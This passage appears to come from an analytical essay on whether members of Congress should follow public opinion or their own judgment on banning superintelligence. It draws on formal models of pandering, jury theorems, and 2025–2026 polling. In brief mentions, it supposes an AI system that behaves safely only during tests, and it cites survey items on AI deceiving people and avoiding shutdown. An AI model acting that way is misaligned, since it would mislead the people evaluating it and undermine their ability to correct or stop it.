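| An official voters cannot remove | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| An elected official who cares more about office (δ > 1) | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| An elected official who cares more about the decision (δ < 1) | 1.15 | 1.63 |

Electing an official who panders is never the best arrangement, because its score is the average of those of a direct vote and an irremovable official. If *m* is greater than π, voters should decide for themselves, and if π is greater, they should choose an official they can't remove. An elected official who cares more about the decision always does better than an irremovable one, because the election removes some officials with bad aims. When *m* is 0.6, that elected official also does better than a direct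 vote once π exceeds about 0.58.

The assumption that officials know the right option is too generous to them, because nobody knows the right answer about superintelligence. Suppose instead that an official who shares voters' aims picks the right option 80 percent of the time, and one with opposite aims picks it 20 percent of the time. Then an irremovable official beats a direct vote only if π is above two-thirds, compared with 0.6 under the original assumption.

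Officials must also study the question to learn which choice is better. Maskin and Tirole assign a cost *c* to studying and a value *G* to making the preferred choice. An irremovable official studies if (1 − *m*)*G* exceeds *c*. An elected official who shares voters' aims studies only if δ is below 1 − *c*/[(1 − *m*)*G*], because they might learn that the better vote is unpopular and would lose them the seat. If *m* is 0.6 and *c* is a fifth of *G*, that limit is 0.5. A member with δ at 0.7 would follow the evidence if someone else supplied it, but won't spend weeks on technical reports when a poll already shows which vote is safe.

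Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may belong with officials voters cannot remove, but that elected officials should make the most important ones, unless a direct vote is better still. A vote on superintelligence is both technical and important. They favor elected officials for important decisions, such as going to war, because high stakes make the official care more about the decision. This lowers δ, the value of re-election relative to the decision, and makes pandering less likely. But their official decides alone, whereas a member of Congress casts one vote of 535 and will rarely change the outcome, so re-election may still matter more to the member than the decision does.

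A large legislature may help in another respect. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who each have private evidence and discuss it behind closed doors. Some misrepresent their evidence to steer colleagues toward the popular policy, but they gain less from doing so as the group grows, because each shares responsibility for the outcome with more people. This finding applies when policymaking is not transparent. A recorded floor vote makes each member individually responsible, and closed discussions make it harder for members to give constituents the explanation that Pitkin demanded.

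Maskin and Tirole also consider a majority that knows what it wants, but whose preferred policy may harm a minority. Officials whom voters cannot remove do best when serious harm to the minority is likely, a direct vote does best when it is unlikely, and elected officials can do best in between. If most Americans came to want superintelligence, this result would be a reason not to decide the question by referendum. The model leaves out harm to foreigners.

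### When voters learn the result too late

Officials' desire to stay in office helps voters if voters can find out before the election whether the first decision was right. Let *f* be the probability that they find out. Maskin and Tirole show that if δ*f* is at least 1, even officials who don't share voters' aims can be expected to make the right first decision, because they fear exposure. Voters then score 1 + π, which always beats an irremovable official and beats a direct vote unless *m* is above (1 + π)/2.

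That requires *f* to be at least one half for an official whose δ is 2. If *f* is a quarter or less, every official may pander. Between those values, officials who share voters' aims follow their own judgment, and some who don't share those aims make the popular choice when it is right. This pandering helps voters because these officials would otherwise choose the wrong option.

Fear of exposure is unlikely to discipline members voting on superintelligence, because the next election would probably come before developers had finished building it, and a disaster might leave no later election. If Congress refused to allow it, voters might never find out whether building it would have been safe, unless another country tried. So *f* is close to zero for most versions of the vote, and fear of exposure can't deter the worst possible mistake.

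The model also weights the two decisions equally, which makes elections look more useful than they would be here. With *m* at 0.6, π at 0.59, δ below 1 and equal weights, the elected official scores 1.23 and a direct vote 1.20. If the first decision counts ten times as much, the elected official scores 6.54 and a direct vote 6.60, because removing a bad official afterwards matters little by comparison. If nothing after the superintelligence vote matters nearly as much, an elected official who panders is about as good as a direct vote, and one who doesn't is about as good as an irremovable official. The choice between a direct vote and an irremovable official depends almost entirely on whether *m* or π is larger.

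Maskin and Tirole suggest one remedy, an independent body that evaluates officials' decisions, like the US General Accounting Office. Before the election, it could assess whether the evidence available to members supported their votes, even though it couldn't yet tell whether superintelligence will turn out well. Maskin and Tirole suspect that voters should not elect the evaluators, because elected evaluators might pander too.

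People may pander less than the model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon 2014), 110 people, mostly undergraduates, played a version of the model for money, with *m* at 0.6, π at 0.8 and no feedback before the vote. Voters re-elected 87 percent of politicians who made the popular choice and 55 percent of those who made the unpopular one. In the sessions with the larger prize for re-election, a politician who shared the voter's aims could expect about 150 points from pandering and 123 from making the right but unpopular choice. Yet across all sessions, politicians who shared the voter's aims pandered in only 19 percent of the cases where the popular option was wrong.

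About half of the voters were willing to give up the power to punish politicians, and doing so paid best at these values. Many others kept elections or chose to decide for themselves, although both paid less. So people may value control over a decision even when having it makes the result worse. Woon (2012), in *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, had already found that voters tend to judge incumbents on past performance, while the theory expects them to consider only whom they want next. However, experiments on undergraduates risking a few dollars are weak evidence about senators with careers and donors to protect.

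### Pandering to look competent

A legislator may pander even if voters have no doubts about the legislator's aims. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed this in 2001 with a model of an executive, such as a president or governor, who faces a challenger. Voters want the policy that works, but they are unsure how good the executive is at identifying it. The executive wants both good policy and re-election. Any executive has better evidence than voters, and a competent one has better evidence than a less competent one. Voters then elect whoever seems more competent, sometimes before they have seen the policy's consequences.

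Agreeing with the public can make an official look competent. Suppose public opposition to building superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of being right. An official who always knows the truth then opposes building 60 percent of the time, while an official who follows evidence that is right 80 percent of the time opposes it 56 percent of the time. Opposition is slightly more common among competent officials, so a less competent one has a reason to imitate them. The effect is small here, since a voter who initially gave the official a 50 percent chance of being competent would raise that only to 52 percent after seeing a vote against building.

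Snyder (2011), writing about Shotts's research, gives the example of Earl Warren. As governor of California, Warren denounced loyalty oaths for university faculty, then proposed them for all state employees seven months later, during a hard re-election campaign in 1950. Shotts believes Warren knew that the oaths were probably useless. In a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, voters apply an "asymmetric burden of proof". They re-elect an official who made a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, and re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

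Let *r* be the probability a legislator assigns to the unpopular option being right, and let *f* again be the probability that voters find out in time. Under that rule, an unpopular vote leads to re-election with probability *fr*, and a popular vote with probability 1 − *fr*. The unpopular vote is safer only if *fr* is above one half. If *f* is below one half, even a legislator who is certain that the public is wrong improves their chances of re-election by voting with it.

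On superintelligence, *f* also depends on how the legislature votes. Suppose the public wants to build a superintelligent system, and the member with the deciding vote believes it would be a disaster. If the member votes no, the system isn't built and voters can never see that the member was right, so *f* is zero and the member loses the seat. If the member votes yes, the member keeps the seat unless the disaster becomes visible before the election. The pressure to pander is therefore strongest when the public wants to build, which is also when pandering is most dangerous. When the public opposes building, a pandering member votes no, and a later legislature can reverse that decision.

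In the 2001 model, an executive will sometimes do better electorally by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad. For example, a senator might be trailing so badly that voters will re-elect them only if events prove them right. The public opposes building superintelligence. If the senator's vote keeps it illegal, nothing will happen to vindicate that vote. If the senator's vote permits it, and the senator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will go well and a 50 percent chance that voters will know in time, the chance of re-election is 15 percent. A senator who cared only about the seat would therefore vote to permit building it.

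In these models, officials who are very likely to win or lose reelection however they vote can follow the evidence with little electoral risk. So can officials who expect voters to learn quickly that an unpopular choice was right. Accurate news coverage usually reduces pandering by helping voters learn this. But Ashworth and Shotts found that fallible coverage can make pandering more likely, because an official who takes an unpopular position may fear that journalists will wrongly condemn it.

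### Fox and Shotts on which kind of representative voters encourage

In the models above, voters get independent judgment mostly when elections matter less. *Delegates or trustees?* (Fox and Shotts 2009) shows that voters can also encourage it through elections. In its model, politicians differ in competence and in policy preferences, and voters deciding whether to keep an incumbent must trade one against the other. Incumbents gain by acting as trustees when voters care more about competence, and by acting as delegates when voters care more about shared policy preferences.

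Voters are most likely to select for competence when they already know politicians' preferences fairly well. Suppose a district opposes superintelligence and its member votes to permit it. If the member has spent years campaigning for AI safety, voters will learn little about the member's aims from this vote and may conclude that the member has seen convincing evidence. If they already suspect that the member secretly favors the industry, the vote will seem to confirm their suspicion.

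Fox and Shotts also find that voters may reward a trustee whose preferences differ from theirs. A district that distrusts markets could re-elect a member who trusts them, if it knows the member's view and values the member's ability. Members who want freedom to use their judgment on superintelligence therefore have a reason to publish their donors and say how much risk they would accept. But voters who value competence still need a way to recognize it, and they can learn very little from a single legislative vote before anyone has built a superintelligent system.

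Campaign promises could give voters better evidence. In an extension of Maskin and Tirole's model, candidates know the right answer and must keep their promises. If they will promise anything to win, they all promise the popular option. If they promise only what they prefer, about a share π of them promise the right option, so with enough candidates voters can work out which option is right by counting the promises for each. Condorcet's much older jury theorem also relies on numbers to find the truth.

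### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with the same probability *v*, which is above one half, and their chances of being right are independent. For odd *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

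C(*n*, *k*) *v*ᵏ(1 − *v*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. The votes resemble tosses of a coin weighted slightly toward the truth, and over enough tosses that small advantage almost always shows.

The theorem gives a strong argument for a referendum only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 435 legislators is right with probability 0.55, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The majority of a million voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right with probability 0.51, but almost certain to be wrong if that probability is 0.49.

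The independence assumption is very unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who vote in secret and never speak to each other can make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. Assuming independence only among people who face the same evidence doesn't solve the problem, because that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then most people who rely on it are more likely to be wrong than right.

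Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, calculate how much this matters. If you know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted to acquit, you should expect the eleventh to acquit too, since the evidence has probably misled them all. Let *e* be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and *M* the probability that a majority interprets it as an ideal observer would. If *M* is the same for all evidence, the majority is right with probability

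*eM* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *M*).

Adding jurors brings *M* closer to 1, so the expression approaches *e*. If the evidence is misleading 20 percent of the time, even a very large group is right only 80 percent of the time.

Evidence about superintelligence comes from a few companies, testers and researchers. If a system behaves safely only during tests, the results will mislead senators, their advisers and every voter who reads about them. Neither a larger legislature nor a referendum would correct that error, although an independent kind of test might. Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and there may not be one for how much risk to accept.

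### An illustrative vote with equal losses

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Building superintelligence would be harmful with probability 0.6 and beneficial with probability 0.4. The public opposes building it. Legislators all receive the same signal, perhaps a classified assessment, which is right 80 percent of the time whether building is harmful or beneficial. Permitting a harmful system and refusing a beneficial one are equally bad.

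Legislators who follow the public always refuse, so they are right 60 percent of the time. Those who follow the signal are right 80 percent of the time, so voters do better with trustees.

Now suppose that a share *b* of legislators always votes to build, perhaps because AI companies fund their campaigns. These captured legislators are right only when building is beneficial, 40 percent of the time. A legislator picked at random is therefore right with probability

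0.8(1 − *b*) + 0.4*b* = 0.8 − 0.4*b*.

This exceeds 0.6 only if *b* is below 0.5. A majority vote of the whole chamber has the same limit for a different reason. If fewer than half the members are captured, the others can outvote them whenever the signal is unfavorable, and the chamber is right 80 percent of the time. If more than half are captured, the chamber always builds and is right 40 percent of the time.

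The two limits are no longer equal if the signal's accuracy changes. If the signal is right with probability *s*, a legislator picked at random beats the public only while *b* is below (*s* − 0.6)/(*s* − 0.4). This limit is one-third when *s* is 0.7 and 0.6 when *s* is 0.9. The limit for a majority vote remains one half. Under a 60 percent rule, captured members can block a prohibition bill with just over 40 percent of the chamber but need 60 percent to pass an authorization bill by themselves.

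If every legislator received a separate, independent signal, a large chamber with no captured members would almost always be right, but the chamber would also be easier to capture. When building is harmful, 20 percent of the honest members receive a mistaken signal and vote to build, so the share in favor is about *b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), where *b* is the captured share of the chamber. That exceeds one half once *b* is above 0.375, so captured members can win the vote with less than half of the seats.

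### When one mistake costs more than the other

Equal losses are a poor assumption if building could cause extinction. Keep the same probabilities, but let wrongful building cost 10 and wrongful refusal cost 1. A legislator with a favorable signal should vote to build only if the expected cost of building is lower than that of refusing. For a signal that is right with probability *s*, that means

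10 × 0.6(1 − *s*) < 1 × 0.4*s*,

6 − 6*s* < 0.4*s*,

*s* > 6/6.4 = 0.9375.

The signal justifies building only if it is right more than 93.75 percent of the time. With an 80 percent signal, always refusing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Following the signal is right more often, but its expected loss is more than three times as large, at 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.28. A sensible trustee would therefore refuse whichever signal they received, and vote as a delegate does.

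More generally, if harm has probability *h* and building wrongly is *k* times as bad as refusing wrongly, a favorable signal justifies building only if its accuracy *s* is above *kh*/(*kh* + 1 − *h*). The table gives the required accuracy for several values.

| Cost of wrongful building relative to wrongful refusal | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.3 | *h* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any signal better than a coin toss | Any signal better than a coin toss | 60% |
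| 10 times | 52.6% | 81.1% | 93.75% |
| 49 times | 84.5% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| 100 times | 91.7% | 97.7% | 99.3% |

The row for 49 times corresponds to Aaronson's 2 percent limit on risk. Someone with that limit who initially puts the chance of harm at 10 percent needs a signal that is right about 85 percent of the time, which might be achievable. Someone who initially puts it at 60 percent needs a signal that is right almost 99 percent of the time, and no present method of testing an unbuilt superintelligence could plausibly be shown to be that reliable.

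Agreement among legislators can't make up for a weak signal that they all rely on. Dietrich and List prove that even a unanimous jury of unlimited size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the evidence isn't strong enough. In the example, a favorable 80 percent signal leaves a 27 percent chance that building is harmful, and with losses of 10 to 1, building is justified only if that chance is below 1 in 11, about 9 percent. A unanimous Senate relying on that signal would still face the 27 percent chance, while a second independent 80 percent signal, also favorable, would reduce it to 8.6 percent, just low enough to justify building. A legislature would therefore gain more from a second source of evidence than from a larger majority.

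Unequal losses also make capture much more serious. Suppose the signal is right 99 percent of the time, so legislators who follow it have an expected loss of only 0.064. If captured members hold a majority, the chamber always builds, and the expected loss is 6. The public always refuses, which gives an expected loss of 0.4. Legislators are then the better choice only if the probability of a captured majority is below about 5.7 percent. Voters who think industry money is more likely than that to control the outcome should prefer a referendum, even though legislators have almost perfect information. The calculation assumes that industry advertising doesn't change the public's mind.

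A reader who thinks delay is the greater danger can reverse the costs. Let wrongful refusal cost 10 and wrongful building cost 1. An unfavorable signal now justifies refusing only if

10 × 0.4(1 − *s*) < 1 × 0.6*s*,

so *s* must be above 4/4.6, or about 87 percent. An 80 percent signal is too weak to justify refusal, and the legislator should vote to build whatever it indicates. Always building has an expected cost of 0.6, following the signal 0.92 and following the public 4. On these costs a trustee would overrule the public every time, and captured legislators would happen to vote correctly.

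The trustee's case for overruling the public then depends completely on how much worse wrongful building is than wrongful refusal, which is a value judgment that the signal can't settle. People who think it is ten times worse should oppose building in this example even after seeing the same favorable signal. A poll that asks only whether people want superintelligence cannot distinguish them from people who oppose it because they overestimate the danger.

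## Surveys of what the public wants and who it wants to decide

### The Future of Life Institute survey

Most Americans tell pollsters they do not want superintelligence under present conditions, but how many would forbid it depends heavily on the other answers offered. The most detailed survey is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It reached 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

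Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. They also read that companies intended to build it, that it might arrive months or even weeks after AI that matches human experts, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

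The firm classed 64 percent of respondents as "not bought in", combining the 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34 percent who would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16 percent were "bought in", meaning they favored development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 percent were "ambiguous". Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

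The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and this grouping supports its position. An AI company could add the 34 percent to the 16 percent who were supportive and report, just as accurately, that half of Americans would accept superhuman AI now or once it is safe. A delegate could take the 64 percent as an instruction to forbid building superintelligence today. But a permanent ban goes further than the 34 percent asked for, and if scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, the same answers would be a reason to vote for authorization.

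Sixty-seven percent of respondents called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called potential human extinction a good reason not to, so at least 33 percent must have accepted both reasons.

### Knowledge and opposition

A trustee might suspect that people oppose superintelligence because they know little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested this by scoring respondents on 16 items about what AI can already do.

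| Items correct | Share of respondents | Not bought in to superhuman AI | Bought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 24% | 72% | 13% |
| 8 to 11 | 61% | 64% | 15% |
| 0 to 7 | 15% | 49% | 23% |

Opposition was highest among people who scored highest on the knowledge test, the reverse of what the trustee suspected. However, the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown. Knowing that it can gives someone a reason to fear superintelligence, unlike knowing that AI can recommend movies, so the score partly measures awareness of danger. Some low scorers may also have been clicking carelessly, which would spread their answers across the options.

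Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Of those who were bought in, 36 percent claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI and 42 percent used it daily. Some of them may have overrated themselves, since Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an August 2026 survey, reports that people's actual knowledge of AI differs from their own estimate of it. But 52 percent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. They presumably know something about AI, though their jobs also depend on it. A legislator who wants to listen mainly to well-informed constituents would hear different advice depending on whether the legislator judged knowledge by test scores or by occupation.

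### How the alternatives change support for a ban

The Sanders-Casar proposal was popular when pollsters described it without offering an alternative. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. The question combined the two measures, so someone who wanted only the pause had to support both or reject both.

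That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with support for forbidding superintelligence, which is much narrower than stopping AI development. A person could want slower progress on ordinary AI and no superintelligence at all. The pause is harder to reconcile with the CBS result because it would halt work on the most advanced systems, at least for a time.

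People often choose a milder restriction when they are offered one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, gave adults four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The poll also found that 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

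The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute asked voters to choose between three policies, two at a time: no regulation, mandatory safety standards, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, standards to the ban by 66 to 21, and the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was standards.

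The institute found a similar effect with data centers. An identically worded local ban won 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with AI safeguards. Many people who choose a ban over no rules would evidently accept rules instead if they were offered.

Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a more recent poll by Bryson Gillette, which asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm had changed both the question and the population it sampled, so the fall from 64 to 58 percent does not show that opposition softened.

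| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on stronger AI, or mandatory standards | 21% for the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% for the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree |
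| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | A pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |

The 82 percent is probably an overestimate because the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The question also offered no competing policy. Even so, only 8 percent disagreed.

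### What a delegate could conclude

The AI Policy Institute's three comparisons give a consistent ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A delegate who relied on them would vote for a ban over leaving advanced AI unregulated, but would also support an amendment to replace the ban with mandatory standards. Whoever decides which amendments reach the floor can therefore decide how the delegate votes, even if constituents' opinions stay the same. An opponent of all regulation could propose standards to defeat a ban in the House, expecting the Senate to let the amended bill die.

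The ranking might not hold for a narrower ban. The institute asked about a ban on all systems more powerful than today's, which would stop a slightly better medical chatbot as well as a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would give up fewer near-term benefits, so more people might prefer it to standards.

The popular options may also differ less in law than in a questionnaire. The standards that voters preferred included safeguards to stop AI from evading human control. If the law required those safeguards and no developer could show that they would work on a superintelligence, strict enforcement would have much the same effect as a ban on building one until it was proven safe.

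A delegate can therefore draw one fairly clear instruction from all these answers, which is to let no one build superintelligence until people can control it. The polls give much less guidance on three questions a bill has to settle: whether a ban should be permanent, how severe the penalties should be, and what would count as proof of control.

### The pace of AI and trust in politicians

Most survey questions about superintelligence come from campaigners or firms that work for them. Polling organizations without a stake in the bill have mostly asked about AI in general. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same result from a survey by AP-NORC,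 a polling center at the University of Chicago. Of the 2,140 adults it interviewed between September 24 and 28, 64 percent said too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

The small difference between February and September suggests that public opinion on the pace of AI is not a passing mood, which matters to a legislator who follows Madison. Naming a foreign rival doesn't reverse that opinion. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

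People can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or school essays, yet have no opinion on superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent named people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent named autonomous AI agents. A ban on superintelligence addresses the fear of autonomous agents more directly than the fear of misuse, which laws against misusing today's systems would do more to address.

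Trustees ask voters to rely on their judgment, but few voters seem ready to do so on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. An earlier release from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share of adults who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters who doubt that officials share their aims have good reason to prefer a direct vote. These polls measure only voters' doubts, which could be mistaken.

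Polls also disagree on which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. In the survey Rutgers described, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Yet 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so a member from either party would hear a similar instruction from the party's own supporters.

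### Scientists, regulators or the public

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The leading answers were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. Neither Congress nor a popular vote was among the top four. People with low knowledge scores put technology companies first for both expert-level and superhuman AI.

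By contrast, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll's sponsor was a new organization that Alex Bores founded after losing a congressional race in which the AI industry opposed him. Bores campaigns on the same idea (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and someone who prefers the public to billionaires might still prefer scientists to both.

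None of these results compares a vote in Congress with a referendum, but they suggest that many people would find the choice between trustees and delegates too narrow, because they want experts to decide. A delegate who followed that wish would vote to give the decision to a regulator, such as the department in the Sanders-Casar bill. The regulator might later approve a system that most constituents oppose, even though the delegate had followed their wishes about who should decide.

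### An experiment in seven countries

Most surveys about superintelligence come from the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best comparative evidence, though it concerns AI regulation more generally. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries supported regulating AI.

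Each respondent then compared nine pairs of hypothetical regulations, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each regulation aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

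Across all pairs, respondents chose proposals with a safety aim 12 percentage points more often than proposals with an innovation aim, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, which shrinks the gap. In the remaining pairs, the result implies that respondents chose safety about 60 percent of the time. That is much lower than the 82 percent who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement, though careless answers would also pull the figure toward 50 percent.

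Countries differed more on who should regulate.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
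| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

The United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, were the only two where respondents did not favor international rules. American legislators acting as delegates would have no clear public instruction to make a ban depend on a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which would make such a treaty harder to defend in China, to the extent that public opinion affects policy there.

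Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, meaning those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but elite respondents did so less strongly. They also preferred governments to technology firms more strongly than other respondents did. If legislators think like the elite respondents, they might permit superintelligence against the public's wishes while insisting that the government supervise it. But Lundgren and Tallberg describe the comparison as exploratory, and the elite respondents are only a rough proxy for legislators, whose own opinions need separate evidence.

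People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly, while ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects, much as opinion on nuclear energy has shifted in response to major events. An accident during a congressional debate could change a delegate's instructions within weeks.

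### Salience

Voters can hold an opinion for years without it affecting how they vote. Gold reported that voters in a poll sponsored by Bores's organization wanted the public to decide AI's future but ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The ranking is more believable because the sponsor would presumably have preferred a higher one.

When an issue has low salience, meaning that voters give it little weight compared with other issues, the threat of defeat puts less pressure on legislators to follow public opinion, and a minority that cares intensely gains power. Suppose 60 percent of a district opposes superintelligence and 20 percent supports it. If one opponent in 30 would switch their vote over the issue, a member who votes to permit building it loses 2 percent of the electorate. If one supporter in five would switch, a member who votes to forbid it loses 4 percent. A member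 who cared only about re-election would side with the 20 percent, even before counting campaign money.

A delegate on principle would still follow the 60 percent, so low salience matters most for members who follow constituents out of fear. If voters aren't paying attention, such a member can vote on good evidence that the majority is mistaken at little risk, but a member with a generous donor can just as safely vote the way the donor wants.

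AI may not stay at the bottom of the list. In June, 74 percent of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute they expected AI to become a more important political issue. A roll call on superintelligence would draw far more attention than a bill in committee, and candidates would use it in their advertisements. Members would have to guess how much voters will care by the next election, and a ranking from September 2026 is a poor basis for that guess.

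### Do citizens want trustees or delegates?

Martini and Marzi (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles*, found the public evenly divided between delegates and trustees, although political scientists have often assumed that citizens prefer delegates. They used a January 2025 survey in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom, with 15,217 usable interviews from YouGov's opt-in panels. Respondents were asked what members of parliament should do when they disagree with their party's voters, and answered on a scale from 0 (follow those voters) to 10 (rely on their own judgment).

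Across the eight countries, 42 percent leaned toward delegates, 43 percent leaned toward trustees and 15 percent chose the midpoint. Answers clustered at both ends of the scale and in the middle, so many people strongly preferred one or the other. Support for delegates was highest in Belgium, at 51.6 percent, and delegates also led in Norway, France and Poland. Support for trustees was highest in the United Kingdom, at 56.3 percent, and trustees also led in Italy and Hungary. Germans were almost evenly split.

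The British result, too, shows how much wording matters. Martini and Marzi cite earlier research in which the British, like the French, Dutch and Americans, leaned toward delegates. Other studies have asked about voters' opinions in general, while the 2025 question asked about a party's own voters. Someone who dislikes partisan politics might want a member of parliament to listen to the whole constituency but prefer independent judgment to obeying one party's supporters. This distinction may matter less than usual for a vote on superintelligence in the United States, where majorities of both parties' voters backed the Sanders-Casar proposal in the Data for Progress poll.

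People who were satisfied with democracy were more willing to trust representatives' judgment. With other factors held constant, extremely satisfied respondents placed themselves about one point closer to the trustee end than extremely dissatisfied ones, the largest association Martini and Marzi found. Voters for populist parties were 0.6 points closer to the delegate end than voters for mainstream parties. People with more education or more interest in politics had a slightly stronger preference for trustees, the opposite of what Martini and Marzi had predicted. These are correlations, and most of them varied considerably in size between countries.

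Citizens could also choose between trustees and delegates based on which they expect to give them what they want. Supporters of a governing party usually have more reason to expect this from representatives who use their own judgment. Martini and Marzi therefore predicted that these supporters would favor trustees and opposition supporters would favor delegates, but they found no significant difference between the two groups.

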